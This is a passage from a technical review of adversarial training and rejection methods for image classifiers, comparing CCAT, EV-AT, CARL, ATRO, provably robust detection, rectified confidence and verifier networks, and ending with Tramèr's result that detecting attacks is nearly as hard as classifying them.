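The PGD-trained network in this table was also trained on batches in which half the examples were clean. Against that network, one long attack found nearly all the successful adversarial examples found by all the attacks combined. Against CCAT, the best single attack found little more than half of those found by all the attacks combined, and an attack started from a random point found almost none. Stutz and colleagues concluded that CCAT is harder to attack.

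The results in the table could also be due to gradient masking, a less favourable explanation. CCAT trains the network to give nearly equal probabilities over most of the budget, and where the output is flat, the gradient gives an attacker little guidance. Confident errors may still exist beyond the flat region, and when different restarts keep finding different errors, there are probably more to find.

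### The re-tests

Pang and colleagues trained an 18-layer network with CCAT and set the threshold to keep 95% of correct predictions. Under 100-step PGD at 8/255, its accuracy on accepted images was 51.7%, while a PGD-trained network with a plain confidence threshold reached 57.3%. When the attack instead tried each wrong class in turn, CCAT's accuracy fell to 34.2%. The accuracy of TRADES with a confidence threshold fell only from 57.6% to 53.7% under the same change. Neither attack was designed to get past the threshold.

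CCAT still looked better than the PGD-trained network at twice the training budget, with 45.1% against 34.8%. But the attack was ordinary PGD, which doesn't try to cause confident errors, and CCAT rejects errors made with low confidence.

Chen and colleagues trained with the smaller of the two budgets for each dataset, then attacked the classifier and the threshold together. The table gives robust accuracy with detection.

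| Dataset and budget | CCAT | PGD training with a confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 83.2% | 91.6% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 75.5% | 0.0% |
| SVHN, 8/255 | 45.3% | 46.1% |
| SVHN, 16/255 | 5.5% | 11.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 27.7% | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 8.8% | 10.5% |

CCAT no longer leads on SVHN, and on CIFAR-10 it is far behind PGD training at the training budget. It keeps an advantage only on MNIST, where PGD training fails completely just beyond its training budget while CCAT still handles three-quarters of the digits. The faded label was meant to give this protection beyond the training budget, but it did not do so on SVHN or CIFAR-10. Chen and colleagues used only l-infinity attacks, so their results do not directly contradict CCAT's good figures for l2, l1 and l0 attacks. But those figures are probably too favourable as well, because they come from the same search that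 missed many l-infinity errors.

The stronger attacks needed less computation than the original ones, so their advantage must have come from a better search method. At each step, the original PGD attack tried to raise the probability of whichever wrong class was most probable. Where all ten classes have a probability near 0.10, a slight lead is a poor guide, and the attack can spend its steps on a class that never reaches high confidence. Targeting each wrong class separately, as Chen and colleagues did, avoids this problem. The original attack also began with steps of 0.001, a thirtieth of the budget. It kept a step only if confidence rose, and otherwise shortened the next one. This method raises confidence reliably but has trouble leaving a flat region or crossing one where confidence dips. Trying several step sizes makes it more likely that one of them will succeed.

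Pang and colleagues offer a partial explanation for why CCAT's confidence might be unreliable. Training calibrates the probability of the true class, while the rejector uses the highest probability, which belongs to a wrong class whenever the prediction is wrong. But the training target also fixes the probabilities of the wrong classes, so a network that matched it everywhere would have no confident errors near the edge of the budget. It seems more likely that the network matches the target only where the training attack searched, much as one-step training protects only against one-step attacks.

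CCAT keeps an advantage when there is no attacker. Pang and colleagues tested ten common corruptions, such as fog, blur and compression, and under each one CCAT was more accurate on accepted images than TRADES with a confidence threshold. For fog, CCAT's accuracy was 76.3% and TRADES's was 63.5%.

### Rejecting images that have hardly changed

The faded label also explains why a perturbation of 0.02 or less was enough to make CCAT reject almost any MNIST digit in Chen and colleagues' tests. A perturbation of 0.02 is a fifteenth of the training budget of 0.3, but it already lowers the target for the correct class to 0.55. On SVHN, where the rejection threshold was about 0.6, a network that matched its targets exactly would start rejecting images at about 6% of the budget.

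For photographs, the target fades even faster relative to the smallest change an image file can record. With a budget of 8/255, changing a colour value by one step uses an eighth of the budget and lowers the target for the correct class to 0.34. When Chen and colleagues counted it as an error to reject an image perturbed by no more than a twentieth of the budget, CCAT failed on every CIFAR-10 and SVHN image they attacked.

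A smaller exponent makes the label fade more slowly. At a tenth of the budget, the target is 0.91 with ρ = 1 and 0.41 with ρ = 10. On CIFAR-10, Stutz and colleagues measured an error with rejection of 72.4% for ρ = 1 and 63.0% for ρ = 10. A slower transition leaves the network confident over a larger region, which presumably makes it easier for an attacker to find a confident error.

### A benchmark of accuracy and ranking together

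Most adversarial training methods were designed to raise robust accuracy, not to support a rejector. Sournac and colleagues asked whether these methods also make confidence more informative. They trained seven methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with two network designs and four ways of varying the training images, and repeated each combination three times. They then tested every network on clean images, attacked images, and images with 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths. Within each comparison, they kept the network, image variations, number of epochs and attack budget the same, but the learning rates differed. The rates for IKL-AT (the newer loss based on TRADES) and EV-AT (the team's own method) started at 0.2 and declined smoothly, while the rates for the others started at 0.1 and fell in steps.

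Their main measure was AUGRC, the average share of accepted errors, whose formula splits neatly into two terms. One term, ½(1 − a)², is what a model with accuracy a would score if every correct prediction ranked above every wrong one. The other is the penalty for imperfect ranking. Applying the formula to the results for the larger network on CIFAR-10, with standard image variations and under AutoAttack, gives the following:

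| Training | Robust accuracy | AUGRC | Part due to accuracy | Part due to ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 51.63% | 12.32% | 11.7% | 0.6% |
| TRADES | 52.92% | 12.82% | 11.1% | 1.7% |
| TRADES with weight perturbation | 55.85% | 11.26% | 9.7% | 1.5% |
| IKL-AT | 56.18% | 11.27% | 9.6% | 1.7% |
| EV-AT | 55.38% | 10.70% | 10.0% | 0.7% |

TRADES is more accurate than PGD training but has a worse AUGRC, because its ranking is worse. Sournac and colleagues' results show the same for IKL-AT, averaged over clean and attacked images and all four kinds of image variation. Its accuracy is 69.90%, compared with 68.05% for PGD training, but its AUGRC is also higher, at 8.00% compared with 7.85%. Higher accuracy alone would lower the AUGRC, so the ranking must have worsened enough to outweigh the gain. A designer who picks the model with the best robust accuracy may therefore get one that is worse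 for rejection.

Sournac and colleagues also measured what share of images a model can accept if at most 5% of the accepted labels may be wrong. Under AutoAttack, the share was 26% for TRADES with weight perturbation, 23% for IKL-AT and 18% for TRADES-EMFF, an earlier method that also models uncertainty. These networks trained with AugMix, which blends randomly altered copies of each image. EV-AT accepted considerably more images under the same error limit.

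Even these figures are probably too favourable. For the PGD-trained network, the probability that a correct prediction ranks above a wrong one was 0.87 on clean images and 0.97 under AutoAttack. An attack should not make errors easier to recognise. The probability likely rose because AutoAttack leaves an image unchanged when it fails, as Pang and colleagues pointed out.

Sournac and colleagues' results with 100-step PGD, which perturbs every image, support this. In networks trained with random patches of the images blanked out, PGD training had an AUGRC of 12.20% under AutoAttack but 15.54% under PGD, even though AutoAttack lowers accuracy more.

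### Evidence instead of scores

EV-AT, short for evidential adversarial training, changes what the network puts out. For each class c, the network produces an amount of evidence e_c, which is zero or more. The class probabilities follow from

α_c = e_c + 1, S = Σ_c α_c, p_c = α_c / S

The numbers α_c define a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. Its average is p, and the total S describes how tightly it clusters around that average. With three classes and no evidence, every α is 1 and each class has a probability of one third. Evidence of 17, 0 and 0 gives α = (18, 1, 1) and probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. Evidence of 179, 9 and 9 gives the same probabilities, but more evidence supports them, so S is 200 instead of 20.

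The rejector uses the entropy of the class probabilities,

u = −Σ_c p_c ln p_c

and rejects an input if u is above a threshold. For 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, the entropy is 0.39, and for three equal probabilities it is 1.10, the maximum. The total S does not appear in this formula, so the two examples with S = 20 and S = 200 would get the same decision. Any benefit from modelling the evidence must come through its effect on training.

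The training loss has two terms. The first rewards evidence for the correct class on the clean image and penalises evidence for the other classes. The second, called the alignment term, compares ln α on the clean image with ln α on an attacked version, which is generated with PGD to maximise the difference. The loss has the same structure as TRADES, but it uses evidence in place of class probabilities and the same distance measure as IKL-AT.

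Sournac and colleagues justify the logarithm with a bound. If an attack changes each ln α_c by at most r, then S changes by a factor of at most e^r and each class probability by a factor of at most e^(2r). For r = 0.1, a class with a probability of 0.05 cannot rise above 0.061. The bound would make confident errors impossible for small r, but nothing guarantees that r stays small on new images under attack.

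The alignment term trains the network to be as confident on the attacked image as on the clean one, whereas CCAT's target would make it unsure. This doesn't particularly encourage EV-AT to reject slightly perturbed images, so it avoids CCAT's worst side effect. But the alignment term also doesn't train the network to become uncertain when an attack succeeds, even though that is one of the aims Sournac and colleagues name.

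### How much EV-AT gains, and from what

IKL-AT is the fairest comparison for EV-AT because both use the same learning rates, weight perturbation and distance measure. With the larger network on CIFAR-10, EV-AT raised accuracy from 69.89% to 71.83% and lowered the AUGRC from 7.99% to 6.52%, averaged over clean and attacked images and all four kinds of image variation. It also did better with an l2 budget of 0.5 and on Tiny ImageNet. EV-AT took about as long to train as IKL-AT and a third less time than TRADES with weight perturbation.

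EV-AT does not always outperform IKL-AT. On CIFAR-100 with standard image variations, IKL-AT had higher robust accuracy (30.77% versus 27.83%) and a better average AUGRC. With random patches blanked out, EV-AT had slightly lower robust accuracy but better average accuracy and AUGRC.

EV-AT's lead in AUGRC also shrinks under an attack that perturbs every image. The table compares EV-AT with whichever other method did best. In the PGD columns, all methods use entropy to decide what to reject.

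| Image variation | AutoAttack, EV-AT | AutoAttack, best other | 100-step PGD, EV-AT | 100-step PGD, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blanked-out patches | 10.42% | 11.17% | 13.14% | 13.41% |
| AugMix | 10.73% | 12.27% | 13.16% | 13.28% |

With AugMix, EV-AT's remaining lead of 0.12 points is much smaller than the run-to-run variation of the runner-up, TRADES with weight perturbation. EV-AT's lead on clean images is more reliable.

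Sournac and colleagues changed parts of the method one at a time to find out which ones matter. These results are averages over clean images and AutoAttack, with AugMix.

| Version | Accuracy | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| Full EV-AT | 71.51% | 6.67% |
| Ordinary cross-entropy on clean images | 69.56% | 7.88% |
| No alignment term | 20.11% | 37.67% |
| No weight perturbation | 68.46% | 8.21% |
| Alignment of α instead of ln α | 67.32% | 10.26% |
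| Alignment of the class probabilities | 64.64% | 10.43% |
| Ordinary cross-entropy attack in training | 71.26% | 6.38% |

Without the alignment term, the network never trains on attacked images, so its collapse is expected. The evidential loss on clean images adds about 2 points of accuracy and lowers the AUGRC by 1.2 points, which is the clearest sign that evidence helps. Weight perturbation, which is not specific to EV-AT, contributes more. Without it, EV-AT's AUGRC is worse than the 7.93% of plain PGD training with the same image variation.

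The last row counts against the method's rationale. Sournac and colleagues designed a training attack that distorts the evidence because they expected this to make the uncertainty more reliable. An ordinary attack that only tries to lower the probability of the correct class gave a better AUGRC, though accuracy was a quarter of a point lower.

### The missing attack on the uncertainty score

EV-AT trains against an attack on the evidence, but Sournac and colleagues did not test it against an attack on the rejector. The evaluation attacks listed in their supplement are PGD with 20 steps, PGD with 100 steps, and AutoAttack. All three are designed to cause a wrong label, regardless of the prediction's entropy, and the supplement does not describe any of them as targeting the uncertainty score.

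An attacker who knows about the rejector would pick a wrong class and raise its probability as far as the budget allows, which also lowers the entropy. The attacker would then repeat this for each of the other wrong classes. The same approach removed much of CCAT's measured robustness on CIFAR-10. In Pang and colleagues' tests, it lowered a PGD-trained network's accuracy on accepted inputs by less than 5 points when the network used a plain confidence threshold.

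An attack on the rejector could do less damage to EV-AT than to CCAT. EV-AT classifies about 55% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under AutoAttack without rejecting anything, and an attack on the rejector cannot change that figure. Such an attack could still worsen the ranking, and with it the AUGRC and the coverage at 5% risk, so the published values of both are best read as optimistic limits. Sournac and colleagues also do not report robust accuracy with detection at a fixed threshold, so it is still unknown whether rejecting uncertain inputs would raise EV-AT's score above 55% once rejected clean images count as errors.

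## Does a separately trained rejector do better than a confidence threshold?

CCAT and EV-AT both reject inputs using a score calculated from the classifier's probabilities. Other researchers have given the network a separate output and trained it to decide when to abstain. Such an output could detect warning signs that the confidence score doesn't reflect. In direct comparisons on CIFAR-10, however, it has usually done worse than a confidence threshold on a PGD-trained network, and at best slightly better.

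### A class for abstaining

Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Playing it Safe*, gave the network one more class than the dataset has. For CIFAR-10 it outputs eleven probabilities, and it abstains if the eleventh, p_a, is the highest. Their training method, Combined Abstention Robustness Learning (CARL), asks the network to label every clean image correctly and to either label or reject every perturbed version. The main part of the loss for a clean image x and its attacked version x′ is

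−ln p_y(x) − λ · ln( p_y(x′) + p_a(x′) )

If the attacked image gets a probability of 0.1 for the correct class and 0.8 for abstaining, its loss is 0.11 before weighting, compared with 2.30 under PGD training. A larger λ makes the network abstain more often. Laidlaw and Feizi also tried a version of the loss that multiplies −ln p_y by −ln p_a, a product that is close to zero if either probability is close to 1.

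Good attacked images for this training were hard to find. Maximising the new loss directly led to gradient masking, so PGD instead maximised the highest wrong-class score minus the higher of the correct-class and abstain scores. A network trained against one version of this attack tended to be weak against another, so the training program chose between versions at random. Accepted errors can also lie in a narrow gap between the regions where the network is correct and where it abstains. A large step jumps over this gap, so for some versions the steps had to shrink during the attack.

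Laidlaw and Feizi compared CARL with a PGD-trained network that rejects any input within a chosen distance of the decision boundary, not with a confidence threshold. The last column below gives the share of CIFAR-10 images for which an attack with a budget of 8/255 produced an accepted error.

| Method | Clean, correct | Clean, rejected | Clean, wrong | Accepted errors under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
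| Baseline, no rejection | 77.1% | 0.0% | 22.9% | 50.9% |
| Baseline, distance 4/255 | 62.9% | 30.1% | 7.0% | 29.2% |
| CARL, sum, λ = 1 | 68.1% | 30.0% | 1.8% | 35.8% |
| CARL, product, λ = 1/2 | 64.4% | 34.3% | 1.3% | 28.2% |
| Baseline, distance 8/255 | 49.7% | 47.7% | 2.6% | 11.7% |
| CARL, product, λ = 1 | 52.8% | 46.5% | 0.8% | 12.1% |

When both methods reject 30% of clean images, CARL makes far fewer mistakes on the rest, but attacks succeed against it more often. The product version with λ = 1/2 beats the baseline at 4/255 by 1.5 points on clean images and 1 point under attack. These are small gains for methods that reject about a third of clean images. If those rejections count as errors, this CARL network's robust error with detection is between 35.6% and 62.5%. The baseline's robust error without any rejection is 50.9%, which is within that range, so the figures do not show whether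 abstaining helps.

The attacks may also have missed some errors. Laidlaw and Feizi ran six attacks on each CARL network and counted an image as an error if any of them succeeded. On the product version that rejected 16.8% of clean images, the best single attack found errors on 48.1% of images, nearly as many as the 49.3% found by all six together. On the version that rejected 34.3%, the best single attack found errors on 22.3%, compared with 28.2% for all six. As with CCAT, a gap like this suggests that there are more errors to find. The baseline was tested with only one kind of attack, so its figures may be too favourable as well.

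*Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (2021) proves that, for two-class problems, a classifier with an abstain option can become more robust only by doing worse on ordinary inputs. The paper lists as an open question whether abstaining gives a better tradeoff than moving the decision boundary.

### A rejection function with a fixed cost

CARL's training loss has no penalty for rejecting a perturbed image. *ATRO* (Kato, Cui and Fukuhara, 2020) uses Chow's penalties, which include a fixed penalty c for every rejection. It trains two functions for a two-class problem. The sign of f(x) gives the label, and the model rejects x if r(x) is zero or less. Training minimises the worst penalty within the perturbation budget. The value of c must lie between 0 and 1/2. At zero, the model could reject everything without penalty, and at 1/2 or more, guessing between the two classes would be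 no worse than rejecting.

Because this penalty changes in jumps, Kato and colleagues replaced it with a loss that suits gradient-based training:

max( 1 + (α/2) · (r − y·f), c · (1 − β·r), 0 )

Here y is +1 or −1, and α and β are positive constants. Suppose α and β are both 1, c is 0.3, and an attack has made the classifier clearly wrong, with y·f = −2. Accepting the input with r = 1 gives a loss of 2.5, while rejecting it with r = −2 gives a loss of 1, so rejecting is better. For a clearly correct prediction with y·f = 2, accepting with r = 1 gives a loss of 0.5 and rejecting with r = −2 gives a loss of 0.9, so accepting is better.

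The argument for a separate function r is that it can reject inputs in any region, whereas a confidence threshold in a two-class problem can reject only inputs for which f is close to zero. Kato and colleagues proved a bound on how much worse the loss can be on new data than on the training data, but only for linear models, where the worst perturbation can be calculated exactly. Extending the method to more than two classes requires additional heuristics.

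### Detection with a proof

Researchers can test CARL and ATRO only with attacks, which may miss errors. In *Provably Robust Classification of Adversarial Examples with Detection*, Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter (2021) also added a class for abstaining, but they trained the network so that a computer can prove, for many images, that no perturbation within the budget makes the network misclassify the image without abstaining.

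The proof uses interval bound propagation, which calculates a lower and an upper limit for every value in the network, layer by layer. If the inputs to a linear layer with weights W and biases b have midpoints m and can vary by s in either direction, the outputs have midpoints Wm + b and can vary by |W|s, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. For the two-input classifier 4x₁ − 3x₂ − 0.4, an attacker could change the score of 0.1 by up to 0.21, so the limits are −0.11 and 0.31. These limits are exact for one layer. In a deeper network they become too wide, because the calculation allows all the values in a layer to reach their worst limits at once.

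An image is safe from the wrong class k if the correct class or the abstain class always has a score at least as high as that of k:

min_z max( z_y − z_k, z_a − z_k ) ≥ 0

The minimum covers all scores z that a perturbed version of the image could produce. The correct class and the abstain class don't each have to beat k for all of these scores, as long as at least one of them always does. Suppose an attacker can set an internal value h anywhere from 0 to 1, and the two differences are 1 − 2h and 2h − 0.5. The correct class loses to k when h is above 0.5, and the abstain class loses when h is below 0.25. But the average of the two differences is always 0.25, so at least one of them is always positive and the image is safe. The actual verification also works by finding a weighted average that stays positive.

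Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*, set out the training loss. It adds together the ordinary loss on clean images, the usual worst-case loss, and a worst-case loss that accepts either answer:

max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} min( L(x + δ, y), L(x + δ, a) )

Training replaces both worst-case terms with upper bounds from interval propagation, so an incomplete search for attacks cannot make the network look safer than it is.

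Obtaining the proof greatly lowers clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Sheikholeslami and colleagues proved a robust error of at most 63.63%, with an error of 55.6% on clean images. At 16/255, the proven bound was 67.92% and the clean error was 66.37%. The network at 8/255 therefore has a clean accuracy of 44.4%, about half that of Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network. Its proven robust accuracy is 36.4%, while Mądry and colleagues' network reaches 44.04% under AutoAttack, but without a proof.

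On MNIST, Baharlouei and colleagues compared networks under PGD with a budget of 0.4. Interval training without a detection class had a clean error of 2.27%, and PGD succeeded on 6.68% of images. The detection class from Sheikholeslami and colleagues reduced PGD's success rate to 4.15% but raised the clean error to 4.74%, adding about as many errors on clean images as it removed under attack.

Baharlouei and colleagues found that several detection classes work better than one, because a single class may not capture every kind of attacked image. An extra layer could merge the classes into one, but it would loosen the bounds used to prove robustness. On their own, most of the added classes detected the same images, and ten classes did worse than one on CIFAR-10. Adding a penalty for neglected classes fixed this and raised proven robust accuracy over a single detection class by more than 5 points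 on CIFAR-10 and 2 points on MNIST.

### Predicting the probability of the true class

Pang and colleagues proposed that a rejector should ideally measure p_y, the probability that the model gives to the correct class, which they called true confidence. It equals the ordinary confidence when the prediction is correct and is lower when the prediction is wrong. If the ordinary confidence is above one half, a threshold of one half on true confidence separates correct predictions from wrong ones perfectly, because a wrong class with more than half of the total probability leaves less than half for the correct class.

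On their PGD-trained network under ten-step PGD, a threshold on true confidence that kept 95% of correct predictions gave 88.75% accuracy on accepted images, compared with 57.23% for ordinary confidence. Accuracy stays below 100% even with true confidence because some predictions have a confidence below one half. For example, a correct prediction with confidence 0.35 has a lower true confidence than a wrong prediction with confidence 0.45 that gives the correct class 0.40.

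A deployed model doesn't know the correct class, so it has to estimate p_y. Pang and colleagues added a second head, a small network of two layers that takes the same internal features as the classifier and outputs a number A between 0 and 1. Multiplying this by the confidence p_m gives the rectified confidence:

R = p_m · A

The ideal value of A is p_y/p_m, which is 1 for a correct prediction and less than 1 for a wrong one. If the model assigns probability 0.7 to a wrong class and 0.2 to the correct class, the ideal A is 0.2/0.7, or about 0.286, and R is then 0.2.

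The classifier and the second head train together on PGD examples x′ with the joint loss

L(θ, x′, y) + λ · [ −p_y ln R − (1 − p_y) ln(1 − R) ]

The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss. The second, which Pang and colleagues weighted equally with λ = 1, is lowest when R equals p_y. The program treats p_y in this term as a fixed target, so that the classifier can't reduce the loss by changing the target. The extra head increased the time for one pass through the training data only from 316 to 320 seconds.

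### The separability theorem

Pang and colleagues proved that rectified confidence separates correct predictions from wrong ones if the second head is accurate enough. They say that A has an error of at most ξ at an input, for some ξ from 0 up to but not including 1, if it meets at least one of two conditions:

|A − p_y/p_m| ≤ ξ/2, or |ln A − ln(p_y/p_m)| ≤ ln( 2/(2 − ξ) )

The theorem covers inputs that meet this condition and have confidence above 1/(2 − ξ). For these, R is above one half if the prediction is correct and below one half if it is wrong.

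With ξ = 0.2, the confidence threshold is 1/1.8 = 0.556. A correct prediction with confidence 0.7 has an ideal A of 1, so the actual A is at least 0.9 and R is at least 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. A wrong prediction with confidence 0.7 and a true-class probability of 0.2 has an ideal A of 0.2/0.7 = 0.286, so the actual A is at most 0.386 and R is at most 0.7 × 0.386 = 0.27. Setting the cutoff for R at 0.5 therefore accepts the correct prediction and rejects the wrong one.

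The value 0.556 comes from the worst cases. For a correct prediction, R is at least 0.9·p_m. For a wrong one, p_y is at most 1 − p_m, so under the first condition R is at most 1 − p_m + 0.1·p_m, or 1 − 0.9·p_m. Both limits equal one half when p_m is 0.556. (The second condition gives a slightly lower limit for wrong predictions.)

Nobody can check at test time whether A is accurate enough, because the ideal value depends on the correct label. The accuracy condition also already implies most of the theorem's conclusion. With ξ = 0.2 and a confidence above 0.556, an A that meets the condition is below 0.9 for a wrong prediction, because the ideal value is below 0.8, and at least 0.9 for a correct one. The second head's output would therefore separate right from wrong predictions without being multiplied by the confidence. The theorem shows that a good estimate of p_y/p_m would be enough, but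 such an estimate is hard to get on images that an attacker has chosen.

Pang and colleagues estimated how hard this is by comparing it to classification with up to 2/ξ classes. For ξ = 0.1 that means 20 classes, and they expected 70% to 90% of ordinary CIFAR test images to meet the condition. They expected the share of images that meet it at every point within the perturbation budget to be similar to what provable defences achieve. Sheikholeslami and colleagues' proofs covered only 36% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255.

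The theorem also doesn't cover inputs whose confidence is too low. Pang and colleagues report that about 50% of images attacked with ten-step PGD benefit from it. In their main experiments, they dropped the confidence threshold and used rectified confidence alone, so the theorem does not directly apply to those results.

### A gain of one point

The main comparison used an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 and 100-step PGD at 8/255 with 10 restarts. These attacks targeted only the classifier. The methods in all rows except the last two build on ordinary PGD training. SelectiveNet trains an extra output to accept a chosen share of inputs, and the energy score combines all the class scores into one number.

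| Rejector | Accepted accuracy, clean | Accepted accuracy, PGD | AUROC, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectified confidence | 86.91% | 58.21% | 0.776 |
| Plain confidence | 86.52% | 57.30% | 0.768 |
| Energy score | 85.34% | 57.04% | 0.763 |
| SelectiveNet | 84.19% | 56.41% | 0.730 |
| CARL | 85.54% | 51.67% | 0.539 |
| ATRO | 73.42% | 36.04% | 0.654 |

Rectified confidence is the only trained rejector that beats plain confidence, and it leads by 0.9 points. If both networks classified 530 of 1,000 attacked images correctly before rejection, the plain threshold would accept about 375 errors and rectified confidence about 361. ATRO's low accuracy on clean images suggests that its classifier is poor, whatever the quality of its rejector. Pang and colleagues ran CARL and ATRO themselves, and the original teams might have obtained better results, but the gaps are large.

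The thresholds in this table keep 95% of correct predictions. Pang and colleagues do not name a separate set of images for choosing the thresholds, so they apparently set each one on the same test images they scored, including the attacked ones. Someone running the classifier could not set thresholds this way.

Much of the small lead may come from the classifier. Under ten-step PGD, the network with rectified confidence was 54.40% accurate before rejection, compared with 53.58% for the ordinary PGD-trained network. Rejection then added 4.0 points for the rectified-confidence network and 3.7 for the ordinary one. The rejector's own contribution to the lead is therefore around a third of a point, which is small enough to be chance.

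Another of Pang and colleagues' experiments is also evidence against the second head. They appear to have tested the jointly trained network with its plain confidence as the rejector. Accepted accuracy under ten-step PGD was 58.49% with plain confidence and 58.39% with rectified confidence. The AUROCs were 0.777 and 0.776. If that is what they tested, the joint loss improves the network a little, but the second head is unnecessary at test time. A likely reason is that the joint loss also trains the confidence. When a prediction is wrong, training can lower R towards p_y by lowering either A or p_m.

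Sharpening the probabilities in the rejection term, by dividing the scores by a temperature of 1/8, raised accepted accuracy from 58.39% to 61.12%. But the AUROC fell from 0.776 to 0.741, and accepted accuracy on clean images fell from 86.91% to 85.18%, so it is doubtful that the rejector improved overall.

### Attacks on rectified confidence

Pang and colleagues also attacked the classifier and the rejector together, using five objectives with 500 steps and 10 restarts each. Some objectives raised the cross-entropy loss and others raised the confidence in a wrong class, and all added a term aimed at the rectified confidence. The last objective targeted each wrong class in turn. They varied the weight of the added term, and rectified confidence did better than a plain threshold in every case.

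In a separate test, they looked for the smallest perturbation that fools both the classifier and the rejector. Fooling the classifier alone took a change of about 15 steps per colour value on the 0 to 255 scale, and fooling both took about 39, compared with the usual budget of 8. But to fool the rejector, the attack had to reach a rectified confidence above the median for the training set, a threshold that would reject half of the training images. A threshold that keeps 95% of correct predictions is much lower and easier to get past. The energy score did almost as well, at about 38 steps.

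Rectified confidence lost its advantage in the re-test by Chen and colleagues, where it did slightly worse than a plain threshold. The two comparisons used different networks, measures and attacks, so the reversal doesn't necessarily mean that rectified confidence is worse. The difference is about one point in each case, and neither comparison gives a good reason to prefer the more complicated method.

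### A second network that checks the first

A rejector that shares most of its layers with the classifier may fail on the same inputs. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, therefore used two complete networks. An ordinary classifier f predicts the label, and a verifier g, which starts as a copy of f, accepts or rejects it. Vashagh and Razavi-Far train g adversarially, on PGD examples with the usual budget of 8/255, but do not describe f as adversarially trained.

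The system rejects an image if the verifier gives too low a probability to the class the classifier chose. Vashagh and Razavi-Far set a separate threshold for each class, using held-out clean images, so that the system rejects about 5% of clean inputs.

Activation signatures are the new element in the training. For each class, the program picks up to 256 internal values of the classifier that best distinguish real members of the class from attacked images that the classifier assigns to it. The training attack then looks for an image x′ that minimises

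L(f(x′), k) − L(g(x′), y) + 0.05 · G(x′, k)

The first term makes the classifier choose a wrong class k. The second makes the verifier miss the correct class y. G measures how far the internal values produced by the image are from the signature of class k, so lowering it makes the image resemble a real member of that class. The verifier learns to give the correct label for such images and to agree with the classifier on clean ones. After training, the system no longer needs the signatures.

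The evaluation attacks targeted both networks. Each attack started from images that the classifier labelled correctly and kept only the perturbed versions that the classifier assigned to a chosen wrong class. Vashagh and Razavi-Far refined AutoAttack's adversarial examples with PGD against the verifier, which avoids the mistake of attacking only the classifier. The table gives the share of these perturbed images that the verifier accepted, averaged over three training runs. STL-10 is a set of larger photographs in ten classes.

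| Attack | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 8/255 | 57.2% | 56.9% | 51.3% |
| Auto-PGD, 8/255 | 57.5% | 56.8% | 51.2% |
| AutoAttack with refinement, 8/255 | 57.1% | 56.0% | 51.3% |
| l2 attack, budget 3 | 95.6% | 94.5% | 37.6% |

The three l-infinity attacks give very similar results, which is a better sign than the disagreement seen with CCAT and CARL. But more than half of the attacks that succeed against the classifier also get past the verifier, and on two of the datasets nearly all do with the large l2 budget.

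The signatures seem to weaken detection. Without them, the verifier accepted 51.1% of the PGD examples on CIFAR-10 instead of 57.2%. They did make the verifier more accurate on clean images. Training against attacks mattered far more. In one run, removing it raised the acceptance rate from 53.8% to 99.8%.

A rough calculation suggests that the two-network system has a higher robust error than a single PGD-trained network. The classifier labels about 93% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. The attack changes at least 96% of those labels, and the verifier accepts 57% of the results, so about 51% of all images end in an accepted error. Adding the 7% that the classifier gets wrong without an attack brings the robust error with detection to about 58%. The true figure is probably higher, because this estimate leaves out correct clean predictions that the verifier rejects, and the attack aimed at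 only one wrong class per image. In Pan and Yao's comparison, an 18-layer network with PGD training and weight averaging had a robust error of 49.5% under AutoAttack without any reject option. However, the two-network system is more accurate on clean images, and its verifier could be improved, since it trained on only half of the training images.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far also tested a plain confidence threshold, and 99.4% of the attacks on CIFAR-10 got past it. That threshold used the confidence of the undefended classifier, which has long been known to fail. They did not test a threshold on the confidence of a PGD-trained network, so their results do not show that a separate verifier does better than such a threshold.

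## Is detecting an attack easier than classifying it correctly?

A detector doesn't have to identify what an attacked image shows, but any advantage this gives it over a classifier is limited. Tramèr (2022) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that, ignoring computing time, detecting attacks within a budget of ε is as hard as classifying them correctly within ε/2. Researchers can therefore check claims about detectors against known results for classifiers.

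A detector here is a classifier with a reject option. It is scored by robust accuracy with detection, under which it may reject perturbed images but not clean ones.

### From a detector to a classifier

Take any detector and a budget ε. Tramèr turns the detector into a classifier that always returns a label:

1. Run the detector on the input x̂. If it returns a label, return the same label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and return the label of that input.
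3. If there is no such input, return a random label.

The classifier's robust accuracy at ε/2 is at least as high as the detector's robust accuracy with detection at ε. To see why, take an image x on which the detector succeeds, and let an attacker move it by at most ε/2 to x̂. If the detector accepts x̂, the label is right, because x̂ is within ε of x. If the detector rejects x̂, the search is certain to find an accepted input, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. The search may find some other input x′ instead, but x′ cannot be far from x:

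d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

The detector gives no wrong labels within ε of x, so its label for x′ is right. The classifier also keeps the detector's clean accuracy, since it copies every label the detector returns.

For example, suppose inputs are points on a line, and a detector labels everything below 6 "cat", labels everything above 14 "dog", and rejects the rest. A cat image at 5 is safe at a budget of 8, because the attacker can move it only as far as 13, where the detector still rejects it. The classifier has to withstand moves of up to 4. If the attacker moves the image to 9, the detector rejects it, so the classifier searches everything within 4 of it, from 5 to 13. The only accepted inputs in that range are below 6, so the classifier answers "cat".

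### From a classifier to a detector

The opposite construction builds a detector from a classifier. The detector rejects any input that has a differently classified neighbour within ε/2, and otherwise returns the classifier's label. Its robust accuracy with detection at ε is at least as high as the classifier's robust accuracy at ε/2.

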